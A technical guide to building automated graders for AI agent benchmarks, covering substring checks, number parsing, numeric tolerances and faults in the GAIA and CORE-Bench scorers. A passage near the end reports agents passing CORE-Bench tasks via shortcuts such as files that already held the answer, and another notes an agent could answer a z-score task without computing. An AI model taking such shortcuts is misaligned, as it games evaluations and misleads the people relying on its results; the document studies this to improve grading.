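A text check gives the same result every time, which can make it look more trustworthy than it is. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" A search for "Paris" accepts the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" on every run. Researchers often test human graders by measuring how much they agree with each other, but that test can't reveal this fault because a single fixed rule has no second grader to compare it with.

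Text checks can stray far from human judgement. Caban cites a substring check whose agreement with human judgement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.049. Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A value of 0.049 therefore suggests that the substring check did little better than chance.

The number comes from Gurram (2026), *Auditing Automated Evaluation, Error Propagation, and Runtime Mitigation in Tool-Using Language Agents*, which compared automatic verdicts on 100 agent runs with those of two people. The abstract gives an agreement of 0.049 with each person, and Caban repeats this, but the detailed results give 0.049 for one and 0.015 for the other. In a later version with three human graders, agreement with their majority verdict was −0.011. All of these values are close to zero, so the discrepancy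 doesn't change the conclusion.

Gurram tested a rule that passes an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference appear in the answer's first 200 characters, or if the answer contains any word from the reference that is longer than three characters. If the reference were "Net worth: £84,250.00", an answer would pass just by containing the word "worth". Gurram describes this rule as common practice in agent benchmarks, but it is far looser than searching for a complete required phrase, as WebArena does.

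The references were also unsuitable because, as the later version explains, they described the task and didn't contain the answer. Other text and number comparisons, including exact match, therefore did poorly too, with a kappa of at most 0.32. The 0.049 is good evidence against matching single words to a vague reference. It is weak evidence about searching a deliverable for a specific value when the reference is correct, and Caban declines to apply it to WebArena or the other benchmarks in the paper.

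Gurram also shows how such a rule can reverse the result of an experiment. In 1,085 pairs of runs, the same model did the same task twice, once normally and once with a wrong value inserted into its first tool call. For example, a request for London's weather might become a request for Manchester's. Under a stricter checker, which examined the tool calls and compared the answer with the data they should have returned, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Under the word-matching rule, it fell by 3.2 percentage points, because an answer with the wrong city's weather still shared words with the reference. Gurram developed the stricter checker partly while looking at the same data, so its exact figures may be somewhat flattering, but inserting wrong values should not have lowered the error rate.

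A developer can run a small version of this experiment on any text check by giving it answers known to be wrong. For the one-line note, useful wrong answers would include the right amount with "not" in front of it, the right amount next to a wrong one, an amount with one digit changed, and an empty file.

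## Reading numbers written in different ways: currency signs, separators, percentages and units

The `check_note` function reads an amount only if it has a pound sign, commas and two decimal places, which is fair because the task text for the note requires this form. The task text for the tax summary lets the agent choose whether to include currency signs, thousands separators and final zeros, so its checker has to treat "£84,250", "84,250.00" and "84250" as the same amount.

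A checker can compare numbers written in different ways in two steps. It first parses each piece of text into a number and a unit, such as 84250 and pounds, or returns an explicit "cannot read". It then checks whether the two parsed values are close enough.

Keeping the steps separate makes faults easier to find. If the parser returns 83750, the agent has the wrong total, but if it returns "cannot read", the agent may have the right total in a form the developer didn't expect. According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, Inspect's `pattern()` function marks the answer incorrect in both cases, but adds the reason "invalid_response_format" when the text doesn't fit the pattern. Inspect's `match()` function can also compare numbers, but gives no reason, so a developer has to read the answer to see what went wrong.

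### The steps of a parser

The order of the steps matters. A parser that deletes commas before it knows what they mean will turn "1,5" into 15.

1. Trim the white space at both ends.
2. Find the sign. A negative number can start with a hyphen or with the Unicode minus sign, and accountants often put negative amounts in brackets, so "(500)" means −500.
3. Record the currency, then remove its sign.
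4. Take the decimal separator from the specification.
5. Remove the thousands separators, but only if they group the digits correctly. "84,250" is fine and "8,4250" is not.
6. Convert or record percent signs, scale words such as "million", and units such as kilometres.
7. Convert the result to a decimal type. Python's `Decimal` stores 0.10 exactly, while an ordinary floating-point number stores a close binary approximation.

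If any text is left over, the parser should return "cannot read". This Python function follows the steps for the amounts in the tax summary:

```python
import re
from decimal import Decimal

CURRENCIES = {"£": "GBP", "$": "USD", "€": "EUR"}
AMOUNT = r"([£$€]?)\s*([0-9]+|[0-9]{1,3}(?:,[0-9]{3})+)(\.[0-9]+)?"

def read_amount(text, default="GBP"):
    text = text.strip().replace("\u2212", "-")   # Unicode minus
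    negative = text.startswith("-")
    if negative:
        text = text[1:]
    elif text.startswith("(") and text.endswith(")"):
        negative, text = True, text[1:-1]
    found = re.fullmatch(AMOUNT, text)
    if found is None:
        return None                              # cannot read
    sign, whole, fraction = found.groups()
    number = Decimal(whole.replace(",", "") + (fraction or ""))
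    return (-number if negative else number), CURRENCIES.get(sign, default)
```

The function returns 84250 and GBP for both "£84,250" and "84250.00", and −1250.50 and GBP for "(£1,250.50)". It rejects "84.250,00" and "8,4250". It treats an amount with no currency sign as pounds because the task specifies pounds. It leaves out step 6 for the same reason, so it rejects "84.25k". It also rejects "£-500" and "84,250 GBP", which are reasonable ways to write an amount, and a developer who finds them in failed runs should add support for them.

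The second line of the function replaces the Unicode minus sign because Python's number functions reject it and NFKC normalisation leaves it unchanged. A contributor to a Python discussion showed that normalisation helps with some other forms that Python rejects, such as a number with a full-width plus sign.

### Why the parser should not guess the separators

"1,234" means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in Britain but 1.234 in Germany, where the comma is the decimal separator. Treating a comma followed by exactly three digits as a thousands separator works for most sums of money, but it makes a German weight of 1,234 kg a thousand times too large.

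Python's number functions accept only a point as the decimal separator and leave local formats to the programmer. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, defended this with the motto "refuse the temptation to guess" in a message quoted in *Unicode minus sign in numeric conversions* (Reedy, 2013). A checker can likewise read the separator from its specification instead of guessing it.

The parser still needs to check where the thousands separators fall. OASIS's *Section 6.13.28 NUMBERVALUE* defines a spreadsheet function that takes the decimal and thousands separators as settings. The function deletes every thousands separator before the decimal separator, even if it is misplaced, so "1,2" becomes 12 if the comma is set as the thousands separator. An agent that wrote "1,2" almost certainly meant 1.2 or left out digits.

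Davis (2009), in *number parsing*, proposed stricter rules for ICU, a software library that handles text and numbers in many languages. He wanted ICU to be somewhat lenient but not to read likely errors as numbers, as it did when it took "1.1" in French text to mean 11. Under his rules, thousands separators are optional, but any that appear must all be the same character and come before the decimal separator. The groups must have three digits, or four, or follow the Indian pattern of two-digit groups before a final group of three, as in 12,34,567. The rules reject "1,2", "12,34" and "1,234,56".

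Some libraries are looser by default. Localize, a library for the Elixir programming language, accepts any group of at least two digits. Its strict mode requires the usual group size for the text's language, so in French it accepts "1 234 567" and rejects "1 23". Strict mode is better for a checker because a badly grouped number may be missing a digit.

Being strict about the kind of space is less useful. The official French thousands separator is a narrow non-breaking space, but most real text uses an ordinary space or an ordinary non-breaking one, according to a code change on GitHub, *Allow alternative space characters as group separator when parsing numbers*. The three look almost the same on screen, and the choice between them doesn't affect the number's value.

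Task writers can avoid most of these problems by asking for plain numbers. *TableSeek* (2026) includes a prompt for questions about tables that contain Roman numerals, number words and values ending in "k", with instructions to convert them all to ordinary digits and to write every date in one format. This simplifies the parser, but an agent can then fail by ignoring the instructions.

### GAIA's number branch, worked by hand

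If Python can read the reference answer as a number, GAIA's scorer, whose code is on Hugging Face, deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer. It then converts what remains to a number and requires it to equal the reference exactly.

| Reference | Agent's answer | After the deletions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | $1,200 | 1200 | Pass |
| 1200 | £1,200 | £1200 (cannot read) | Fail |
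| 1234.56 | 1.234,56 | 1.23456 | Fail |
| 12 | 1,2 (one and a fifth) | 12 | Pass |
| 17 (per cent) | 17% | 17 | Pass |
| 17 (per cent) | 0.17 | 0.17 | Fail |

The pound sign causes a failure only because it isn't on the list of characters to delete. When an agent writes decimal commas, deleting commas can make the check reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. For example, a correct "1.234,56" becomes 1.23456 and fails because it is now a thousand times too small, while "1,2" becomes 12 and passes if the expected answer is 12.

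The scorer also has no separate result for answers it can't convert to a number. It substitutes infinity, which normally differs from the reference, so the answer fails. But Python also converts the word "Infinity" to infinity, so if that were the reference, every unreadable answer would pass, including "I don't know". Such a question is unlikely, but returning a separate "cannot read" value would remove the risk with no downside.

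#### References that take the wrong branch

The scorer checks whether the reference is a number without first removing any characters, so it can choose the wrong comparison for a number written in an everyday style.

Python can't parse the reference "1,234" as a number because of the comma, and the scorer treats any reference that has a comma and can't be parsed as a number as a list. It therefore splits "1,234" into two items, 1 and 234. The answer "1234" fails because it has only one item. The answers "1,234" and "1; 234" both pass because they split into the same two items as the reference.

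Thousands separators can also make a correct list of numbers fail. If the reference is "1200, 3400" and the agent answers "1,200, 3,400", the scorer splits the answer into four items and fails it. Separating the amounts with a semicolon doesn't help, because the scorer splits at both semicolons and commas. Dollar signs don't affect the result, since the scorer deletes them from each numeric item.

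The scorer treats a reference of "17%" as text and deletes all punctuation, including decimal points. The reference and an answer of "1.7%" both become "17", so the answer passes although it is ten times too small.

These examples show how the code handles particular inputs, but they don't measure how often GAIA misgrades real answers. The GAIA leaderboard lists a system with a test score of 93.36% in June 2026, so the scorer can have wrongly rejected at most 6.64% of that system's answers. The score doesn't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

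The faults matter more to someone who reuses the code with new reference answers. EvalScope's *GAIA* describes a version of the benchmark for another evaluation tool, with a scorer copied word for word from the original. A developer who uses the scorer for a different task should store reference numbers as plain digits, without commas, currency signs or percent signs.

### Comparing the unit as its own field

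Adding the pound sign to the list of deletions would let "£1,200" match 1200. Inspect's `match()` function does this when it compares numbers, removing dollar, euro and pound signs along with commas. But a checker that removes these signs can't tell the currencies apart, so a tax summary with a total of "$84,250" passes against a reference of "£84,250". priceR's *currency_to_numeric* (2025), a function for the R programming language, also discards the currency, turning "£22" and "¥30000" into 22 and 30000.

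The remedy is to keep what the parser removed and compare it separately. `read_amount` returns 84250 and USD for "$84,250". The number matches the reference but the currency doesn't, so the checker can report a wrong currency instead of a wrong amount. A sign alone may still be ambiguous, since "$" can mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. If the difference matters, the task text should ask for a code such as USD, preferably in a separate column. Draft wording in a W3C mailing-list message from Greiner similarly recommends exchanging data in a data structure rather than as a string such as "€2000.00".

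#### Percentages

Suppose a task asks what share of the client's total came from dividends. The answer is about 10.1%, which an agent might write as "10.1%", "10.1" or "0.101". GAIA's scorer would convert "10.1%" to 10.1, while the OASIS function divides by 100 for each percent sign and returns 0.101. Either convention works if the checker applies it to both the answer and the reference.

A number without a percent sign is harder to interpret. A parser could assume that anything below 1 is a fraction and multiply it by 100. That turns 0.101 into 10.1, but it also turns 0.5 into 50, even if the 0.5 stood for half a per cent.

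*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets a parsing rule in advance for each numeric column. Its benchmark has 410 tasks in which an agent answers a question with a complete table. The checker reads "3.5%" as 3.5 if the column is in percentage points and as 0.035 if it is in fractions. It reads a number without a percent sign directly in the column's unit, so 0.035 fails in a column of percentage points where the reference value is 3.5. A separate setting controls whether the checker accepts a percent sign at all.

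At least two reviewers write these settings independently for each task and must agree on them before the task is added to the benchmark. That should catch many careless choices. But the agent sees only the question and the data files, not the settings. If the question doesn't specify whether to write 3.5% as 3.5 or 0.035, an agent can lose the point by choosing the form the settings don't accept. Li and colleagues rightly ask their reviewers to check that the settings enforce only distinctions the question requires.

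#### Scale words and other units

The unit is often not written next to the number. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examines a long financial document in which headings such as "(Rs. in lakh)" give the unit for the rows below. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so confusing them changes an amount by a factor of 100. In this document, 666 lines give the unit as lakh and 50 give it as crore. The heading that sets a figure's unit is a median of 13 lines away from the figure, and at most 143.

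An agent that copies only the nearby rows can easily lose the unit, and so can the person who writes the reference. If both omit it, a comparison of bare numbers will pass the answer despite the missing unit. The reference should therefore store the unit with the number. When a submitted table puts the unit in a column heading, such as "Amount (£000)", the parser has to read the heading too. An amount of 84.25 in that column means £84,250, but it still breaks the tax task's requirement to give amounts in pounds.

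If a task allows several units, the parser can convert them to one. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* lists separate types for currency, distance, duration and other values in WebArena-Verified. The distance type converts common units to a single one, and the duration type can read "1h 30m". Exact equality is usually too strict after conversion. For example, 12,742 km is correctly rounded to 7,918 miles, but 7,918 miles converts back to about 12,742.8 km.

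A grader also needs a rule for empty cells. In DataSpace, an empty cell and words such as "null" and "none" all count as a missing value in a numeric column, and a missing value matches only another missing value. So if an agent leaves the Dividends cell blank when the correct value is zero, the cell doesn't match.

### Dates

Dates can be ambiguous in the same way as separators. "6/2/2010" is 2 June to an American and 6 February to a Briton. W3C's *tabular data model*, a standard way of describing tables, resolves this with a date format declared in the column's description. If the format is M/d/yyyy, the parser reads the cell as 2010-06-02. Without a declared format, the cell stays as text.

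DataSpace accepts dates only in the international order of year, month and day. If a column contains dates without times, it also accepts a date with the time set to midnight, because many programs add this automatically, but it rejects any other time. It converts times with a stated time zone to a common time zone before comparing them, since the same moment can fall on different dates in London and Tokyo.

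### How a crude comparison can spoil the reference data

Parsing errors can also corrupt the reference answers. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) is a benchmark of 228 tables on Korean and general topics, which agents fill in by searching the web. One question asks for every low-cost airline operating in Korea, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and fleet size.

An AI agent builds each reference table from web searches, and a separate pass then looks up every value again. If agreement between the two is below 60% for a column, the system drops that column and rewrites the question so that it no longer asks for it. This is meant to remove facts on which sources conflict, such as rankings that change often.

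Jeong found that a naive comparison also dropped sound columns, because the two passes had often found the same fact but written it differently. One might give a president's term as "1948-1960" and the other as two full dates, or one might give a planet's diameter as "12,742 km" and the other as 12742. Such mismatches affect numbers and dates most, so the benchmark would have lost some of its most easily checked questions. The same code also grades the agents, so it would have marked an answer of "12,742 km" wrong when the reference was 12742.

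Jeong's solution was to use a single comparator, which accounts for each value's type, both to build the references and to grade answers. It removes thousands separators and trailing units before comparing numbers, and allows some numeric difference. It compares dates at the level of detail they share, so a year matches any full date in that year. Jeong reports that this change kept the sound columns and dropped only the unreliable ones, but gives examples rather than a count, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

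Using the same comparator to cross-check references and grade answers ensures that a difference in form accepted in the references is also accepted in an answer. However, any fault in the comparator affects both jobs. Since it discards units, "12,742 miles" would match "12,742 km" in both the cross-check and grading. Jeong had a language model review answers that the comparator had rejected, but only in columns of names, places and free text, so the review couldn't catch a misread number or a wrong answer that had passed.

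The two jobs also need different rules for dates. When two sources describe the same event, a bare year in one doesn't contradict a full date in the other, so the column should stay. But if a question asks for a full date, the answer "1948" is incomplete. The same parser can do both jobs if it records how precise each date is. The cross-check can then accept a bare year, while the grader requires the precision the question asked for.

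## Choosing a numeric tolerance

Once a parser has turned "£84,250" into 84250, the checker needs a rule for how far that number may be from the expected answer. A good tolerance is at least as large as the biggest difference between two correct answers and smaller than the smallest mistake that matters.

### When exact equality is right

The tolerance should be zero when only one number is correct. This is usually true of counts, such as the number of dividends a client received, and always true of identifiers, since accounts 10482 and 10483 belong to different people. It is also true of money when the task and its records use whole pence. A relative tolerance is a poor choice for counts because it can accept off-by-one answers, as happened in Xin's audit.

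Exact equality is unreliable for numbers in binary floating point, the format most programs use for numbers with decimals. It stores a number as a whole number multiplied by a power of two, so it can't store 0.1 exactly, just as a third can't be written exactly as a decimal. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, not 0.3. The order of additions can also change the result. Python calculates (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6.

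Two agents can therefore add the same dividends in different orders and get slightly different totals. For 200 payments that add up to about £84,250, the difference is at most a few billionths of a pound, but an equality check would fail one of them. Python's `Decimal` type avoids such errors in the checker's own arithmetic, but the checker still needs a small tolerance because the agent may have used floating point and written 84249.99999999999 in the file.

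### Absolute, relative and combined tolerance

Let x be the agent's answer, r the reference, a the absolute tolerance and p the relative tolerance. There are two common ways to combine the tolerances.

```
Absolute:               |x − r| ≤ a
Relative:               |x − r| ≤ p × |r|
Combined, by adding:    |x − r| ≤ a + p × |r|
Combined, by maximum:   |x − r| ≤ max(a, p × |r|)
```

An absolute tolerance suits the tax summary, where a £5 error is equally wrong in small and large rows. A relative tolerance suits measurements of very different sizes, such as the lengths of rivers and insects. In a combined tolerance, the absolute term a matters most for reference values near zero, and the relative term p matters most for large ones.

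Some tasks need only a one-sided limit. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 146 tasks on data about gene activity at different positions in a tissue. Its number checker supports absolute and relative tolerances, and rules that accept any answer above a minimum or below a maximum.

#### Why Python and NumPy can disagree

Python's `math.isclose` and `isclose` in the numerical library NumPy both combine the two kinds of tolerance, but with different formulas and defaults.

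```
math.isclose(x, r):    |x − r| ≤ max(a, p × max(|x|, |r|))
                       defaults: p = 0.000000001, a = 0

numpy.isclose(x, r):   |x − r| ≤ a + p × |r|
                       defaults: p = 0.00001, a = 0.00000001
```

For the tax summary's total of £84,250, Python's default tolerance is less than a hundredth of a penny, while NumPy's is about 84p. Answers of £84,250.004 and £84,250.80 both fail Python's check and pass NumPy's, but the second is wrong if the task requires amounts accurate to the penny. A developer should set both values explicitly.

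Python's function scales the relative tolerance by the larger of the two numbers, so their order doesn't matter. NumPy's function scales it by the second argument, so the order can change the result. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the reference total is £84,250 and the agent's total is £85,100, which is £850 too high. If the reference comes second, NumPy's limit is £842.50 and the answer fails. If the agent's total comes second, the limit is £851 and the answer passes. Python's function passes it in either order.

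A checker should multiply the relative tolerance by the reference value, so that an agent can't widen the limit by giving a larger answer. Python's `math.isclose` multiplies it by the larger of the two values. This makes little difference at a tolerance of 1%, but at 50% the function accepts an answer twice the size of the reference.

#### Relative tolerance near zero

A relative tolerance shrinks with the reference value and becomes zero when the reference is zero. Suppose a client's gains and losses cancel out, so the correct total is zero. An agent that calculates 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 in floating point gets about 0.00000000000000006. This error is negligible, but a purely relative check rejects the answer, as does `math.isclose` with its default settings.

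One *SpatialBench* task has a reference answer close to zero. The agent must scale the gene readings in each cell, take logarithms and convert each gene's values to z-scores, which measure how far a value is from that gene's average. It then reports the average z-score of the gene Gad2, which is zero by definition, apart from floating-point error. Workman and colleagues therefore sensibly use an absolute tolerance of 0.05.

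The tolerance is suitable, but the average is a poor test of the agent's work because it would still be about zero if the agent skipped the scaling or the logarithms. An agent that knows the definition of a z-score could also answer 0 without opening the data, although the paper says that its numeric questions require real computation. No tolerance can fix this, but asking for the z-score of one particular cell would be a better test.

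An absolute tolerance can be too loose when the reference value is very small. NumPy's default absolute tolerance is harmless for amounts in pounds, but if the correct concentration of a substance is 0.000000002, it also accepts 0.000000008, which is four times the correct value.

#### Values that are not ordinary numbers

Floating point has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results. Any comparison with NaN using <, ≤, > or ≥ is false. A checker that fails an answer only if |x − r| > a therefore accepts NaN, while one that passes an answer only if |x − r| ≤ a rejects it.

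Infinity causes a similar problem in a hand-written version of the symmetric formula. An infinite answer makes both the difference and the limit infinite, so it passes whatever the reference is. The two library functions handle this case correctly. The `read_amount` function for the tax summary avoids both problems by accepting only digits.

### Deriving a tolerance from rounding

Differences caused by rounding are the easiest to calculate. A correctly rounded number differs from the exact value by at most half a unit in the last digit kept. That is 0.005 for an amount in pounds and pence, 0.05 for an answer to one decimal place, and 500 for an answer to the nearest thousand.

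The half-unit limit works best when the reference is unrounded. Suppose a dividend is exactly £10.125. A spreadsheet normally rounds it to £10.13, but Python's `Decimal` rounds halves to an even digit by default and gives £10.12. Both are half a penny from the exact value and pass. If the developer had stored £10.13 as the reference, £10.12 would be a full penny away and would fail. The one-penny limit the tax checker has used so far is therefore reasonable when the reference and the answer have been rounded separately.

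The checker should compare these amounts as decimals. In floating point, 84250.005 minus 84250 is slightly more than 0.005, so an answer exactly at the limit fails.

#### Rounding many items before adding them

The instructions for the tax summary let agents round before or after adding up. If every payment in the records is in whole pence, the choice makes no difference. But suppose the client has 200 dividends converted from dollars, with fractions of a penny. Rounding can change each by up to £0.005, so the two methods can give totals up to 200 × £0.005 = £1.00 apart. An agent that follows the instructions could then fail the requirement to be accurate to the penny.

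The difference is usually much smaller because some payments round up and others down. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.5p and 0.5p, their total is typically about 4p. However, if the same payment of £42.504 occurs 200 times, every payment rounds down and the total is 80p too low.

Raising the tolerance to £1.00 would cover the worst case, but it would also accept a summary that omits a 60p dividend. Stating in the task text when to round is safer. If the developer wants to leave the choice open, the checker can calculate the total both ways and accept only answers within half a penny of either result.

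#### When the format rule and the tolerance contradict each other

A very small tolerance can make a task impossible. Suppose the task text requires two decimal places, but the checker recalculates a total of 84,250.004 from the client's records and allows an absolute difference of 0.000001. No answer in the required format can pass, because the closest one, 84,250.00, differs from the checker's total by 0.004.

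| Agent's answer | Two decimal places? | Within 0.000001? | Within 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84250.00 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 84250.004 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 84250.01 | Yes | No | No |

No answer can pass both the format rule and the smaller tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.005, the correctly rounded 84250.00 passes both checks. The developer could also round the reference to two decimals before comparing, as long as the agent and the checker round halves the same way.

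If the reference is 84,250.00 instead, the same tiny tolerance rejects an answer of 84,250.004. This is fair only if the task text specified two decimals.

Milsom's tax checker requires amounts rounded to two decimals and applies a tolerance of one millionth. Even if that tolerance is absolute, the two rules are compatible as long as the client's source files contain only whole pence. Currency conversion can produce fractions of a penny, and rounding them can change an amount by more than the tolerance. A developer who reuses such a checker on converted currencies should first run it on a correctly rounded reference solution, which will fail if the rules conflict.

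### Why a percentage of the total can hide an error

A 1% tolerance applied only to the total would pass the incomplete file, which is missing a £500 dividend. Comparing every row exposes the error:

| Row | Reference | Agent's amount | Error | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61,400.00 | 61,400.00 | 0% | Yes |
| Gains | 14,350.00 | 14,350.00 | 0% | Yes |
| Dividends | 8,500.00 | 8,000.00 | 5.9% | No |
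| Total | 84,250.00 | 83,750.00 | 0.6% | Yes |

The missing £500 is a large share of the dividends but a small share of the total. Checking components also catches errors that cancel out in the total. If an agent records £500 of income as a gain, the total is still exactly right even though two rows are wrong.

Even when each row is compared separately, a 1% tolerance is too loose for this task, since it would allow Income to be £614 too low. Correct tax summaries have no legitimate reason to differ by that much. A percentage tolerance is appropriate only if the developer can explain why correct answers would vary by that amount.

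### When several methods are valid

In scientific work, two competent analysts can make slightly different choices and get different but correct numbers. Rounding rules don't cover this variation, so the developer has to measure it. Workman and colleagues calculate the answer by several valid methods, look at the range of results, and set a tolerance that accepts all of them and rejects wrong approaches. They then test the tolerance on deliberate edge cases, such as off-by-one errors.

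One of the paper's tasks is to remove cells with very few detected molecules and report how many cells remain. The reference is 1,374,915, and the checker allows a difference of 50 cells, or less than 0.004%. This allows for small choices, such as whether to remove cells with fewer than 10 molecules or with 10 or fewer, but the checker still rejects a filter that removes 40% of the cells. The paper generally recommends tolerances of 50 to 100 cells for such counts and 0.05 for normalised values such as z-scores. For the percentages of different cell types, it typically allows 3 to 5 percentage points.

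These examples show that not every count needs an exact match. A fixed file has one correct row count, but the number of cells left after filtering depends on the filter.

The tolerance of 50 cells may be too small for this task. The instruction, as printed in the paper, is to "filter cells with very low total UMI counts" (counts of detected molecules), without a threshold. For a related filter, on the number of genes detected in a cell, the paper calls any minimum from 5 to 20 reasonable for some technologies. If two reasonable thresholds give cell counts that differ by more than 50, the checker will reject one of them.

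Workman and colleagues attribute the low scores on these tasks largely to models that use minimums of 100 to 200 genes, which suit a different kind of data. That is plausible, but Claude Opus 4.5 typically used a minimum of 10 genes and still passed only 21.7% of the quality-control tasks. It may have made other mistakes, or the tolerances may have been too tight for some valid choices. Other filtering tasks in the benchmark have much looser tolerances, and one allows a difference of 6,265 cells. If a threshold matters, the simplest remedy is to state it in the task text.

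### When the answer changes from run to run

Some programs use random numbers, so the same code gives a slightly different result each time. A developer can run the code several times and base the tolerance on how much the results vary. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents must reproduce published research, sets tolerances this way.

The benchmark draws on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, an agent gets a paper's code and data and a short guide to them. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as a model's test accuracy. It passes only if it answers every question about that paper correctly.

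The researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand. They used the three results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. An agent's answer had to fall in that range.

#### Deriving the width of the interval

Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 91.2%, 91.5% and 91.8%. Their mean is 91.5% and their standard deviation s is 0.3 percentage points.

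A new result could differ from this mean for two reasons. Individual runs vary, with an estimated variance of s², and the mean of three runs is also uncertain, with a variance of s²/3. These add up to s² × (1 + 1/3), so the typical gap between the mean and a new result is s × √(4/3).

If the results follow a normal distribution and their true spread is known, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the formula uses a larger multiplier, 4.303, from Student's t distribution.

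```
half-width = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)
           = 4.303 × s × √(4/3)
           ≈ 4.97 × s
```

With s = 0.3, the half-width is about 1.5 percentage points, so the checker accepts accuracies from about 90.0% to 93.0%. The range is this wide mostly because there are so few runs. With ten runs, the half-width would be about 2.37 times the standard deviation instead of about 5 times.

A 95% interval rejects about one correct result in 20 even when it works as intended. If a task has two independent questions whose answers vary randomly between runs, a correct reproduction fails at least one of them nearly 10% of the time. A developer who wants fewer false negatives can use a 99% interval, but with only three runs that interval is more than twice as wide.

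#### What happens when all three runs agree

If the code has no randomness, the three results are identical and s is zero. The half-width is then 4.97 × 0 = 0, so the interval is a single number and the checker tests floating-point results for exact equality.

This was usual in CORE-Bench, where Siegel and colleagues report that only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary randomly. For numeric answers among the other 164, the formula does not allow for rounding or for tiny numerical differences between computers. An agent can pass by copying a printed result in full but fails if it rounds the result.

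In Anthropic's example, the rejected answer of 96.12 was about 0.00499 from the reference. A rounding tolerance of half a unit in the second decimal place (0.005) would have accepted it.

To fix this, the checker can use the rounding allowance as a minimum whenever the half-width calculated from the runs is smaller. The rounding allowance depends on how many digits the task requires, but Mohl and colleagues found CORE-Bench tasks that didn't specify this. The text of those tasks therefore also needs to be changed to state the number of digits.

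#### How hand review changed the score from 78% to 95%

The fault became visible in December 2025, when strong agents began to solve most of the tasks. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard agent software. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in Claude Code, the company's agent software, it scored 78% under the original grading.

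Carlini also reported several grading problems. After checking the model's answers by hand, the team graded eight tasks as correct. It removed a ninth because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. These corrections raised the score by 17 percentage points, to 95%. Changing the software had already added 36 points.

The collapsed intervals account for only part of those 17 points. Some tasks were underspecified, so the grading rejected valid interpretations, and the agent often solved a task by a correct method that the team hadn't anticipated. The post doesn't say how many of the eight tasks each problem affected, so we know that a zero tolerance caused false negatives but not how many.

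The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the scores as 77.78% and 95.5%, which match 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. That is a gain of seven passes rather than eight. The figures would be consistent if the agent had originally passed the removed task, but neither the post nor the leaderboard states whether it did.

The leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for this run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is second, with 62.22%, and might also score higher if its failures were reviewed. The fair comparison is therefore between 77.78% and 62.22%, both under the original grading.

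According to the team, these errors were much harder to see when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. At that point, most failures were real. As agents improve, the real failures disappear and the grading errors remain, so grading errors make up a growing share of all failures.

The hand review corrected false negatives, but the benchmark had false positives too. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the records of agents' runs and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as files that already contained the answer. A strict tolerance does not catch these shortcuts, because a copied number can match the reference exactly. They also found 15 faulty tasks, including some with wrong reference answers and some that were impossible.

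Nadgir and colleagues corrected these problems in a new version with 39 tasks. Of the 56 failures they examined on it, only two came from precision or rounding, while 18 came from using the wrong measure or calculation. Numerical failures on the new version therefore mostly reflect real mistakes.

### Testing how many wrong answers a tolerance accepts

Calculating the legitimate differences gives a lower limit for the tolerance. A developer can then check whether the tolerance is also small enough by applying it to answers known to be wrong. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) did this for 722 short numerical programs that agents must speed up without changing the results.

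Whole numbers and true-or-false values must match exactly. For floating-point output, the checker applies the combined formula a + p × |r| to every number, with p = 0.001 and a = 0.00001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

Agents may speed up a program by adding numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The checker allows for this by raising a where necessary:

```
a is at least  ε × √(number of terms in the sum) × largest reference value
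```

Here ε measures the precision of the number format. The formula uses the square root because independent rounding errors partly cancel, just as rounding 200 dividends typically shifts their total by about 4p rather than £1. The allowance for a sum of a million terms is therefore 1,000 times that for a single term.

Budanaz and colleagues then damaged the correct output of every program in 17 ways. The tolerance they used in their experiments accepted at most 2.1% of the damaged outputs for programs that test small loops and at most 7.0% for programs from scientific computing.

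Some of those errors were small enough to pass the check on each number but added up over the whole output. The researchers therefore added a second check on the combined size of all the errors, which reduced the 7.0% to at most 3.2%. The second check seems to leave plenty of room for legitimate rounding. Correct programs that a compiler had heavily optimised used no more than 3.8% of the permitted error, although an agent might rearrange a calculation more drastically than a compiler does.

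These percentages depend on the 17 kinds of damage, and agents may make other mistakes, so they don't give the chance that an agent's wrong answer will pass. They are still a better guide to choosing a tolerance than feel, because they show how changing the checker affects both false positives and false negatives.

Sometimes no tolerance can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. At least for most number formats, the benchmark labels a case "ungradeable" instead of failing the agent if rounding alone could use up the whole relative tolerance. On some of the original inputs, large numbers cancelled each other out, so the tolerance could not separate harmless reordering of operations from real errors. The researchers therefore designed the inputs and the tolerance together.

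The same approach works for the tax summary. If a client's records include a 60p dividend and rounding can change the total by £1, a grader can't reliably tell from the total whether the agent missed that payment. The developer can supply records in whole pence, or make sure the smallest payment is much larger than any rounding difference.

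## Comparing CSV files: parsing, columns and cells

A checker has to turn a CSV file into cells before it has any numbers to compare. Comparing the raw bytes instead fails because programs write the same table in different ways:

| Choice | Two common ways to write it |
|---|---|
| Line endings | A line feed, or a carriage return and a line feed (Windows) |
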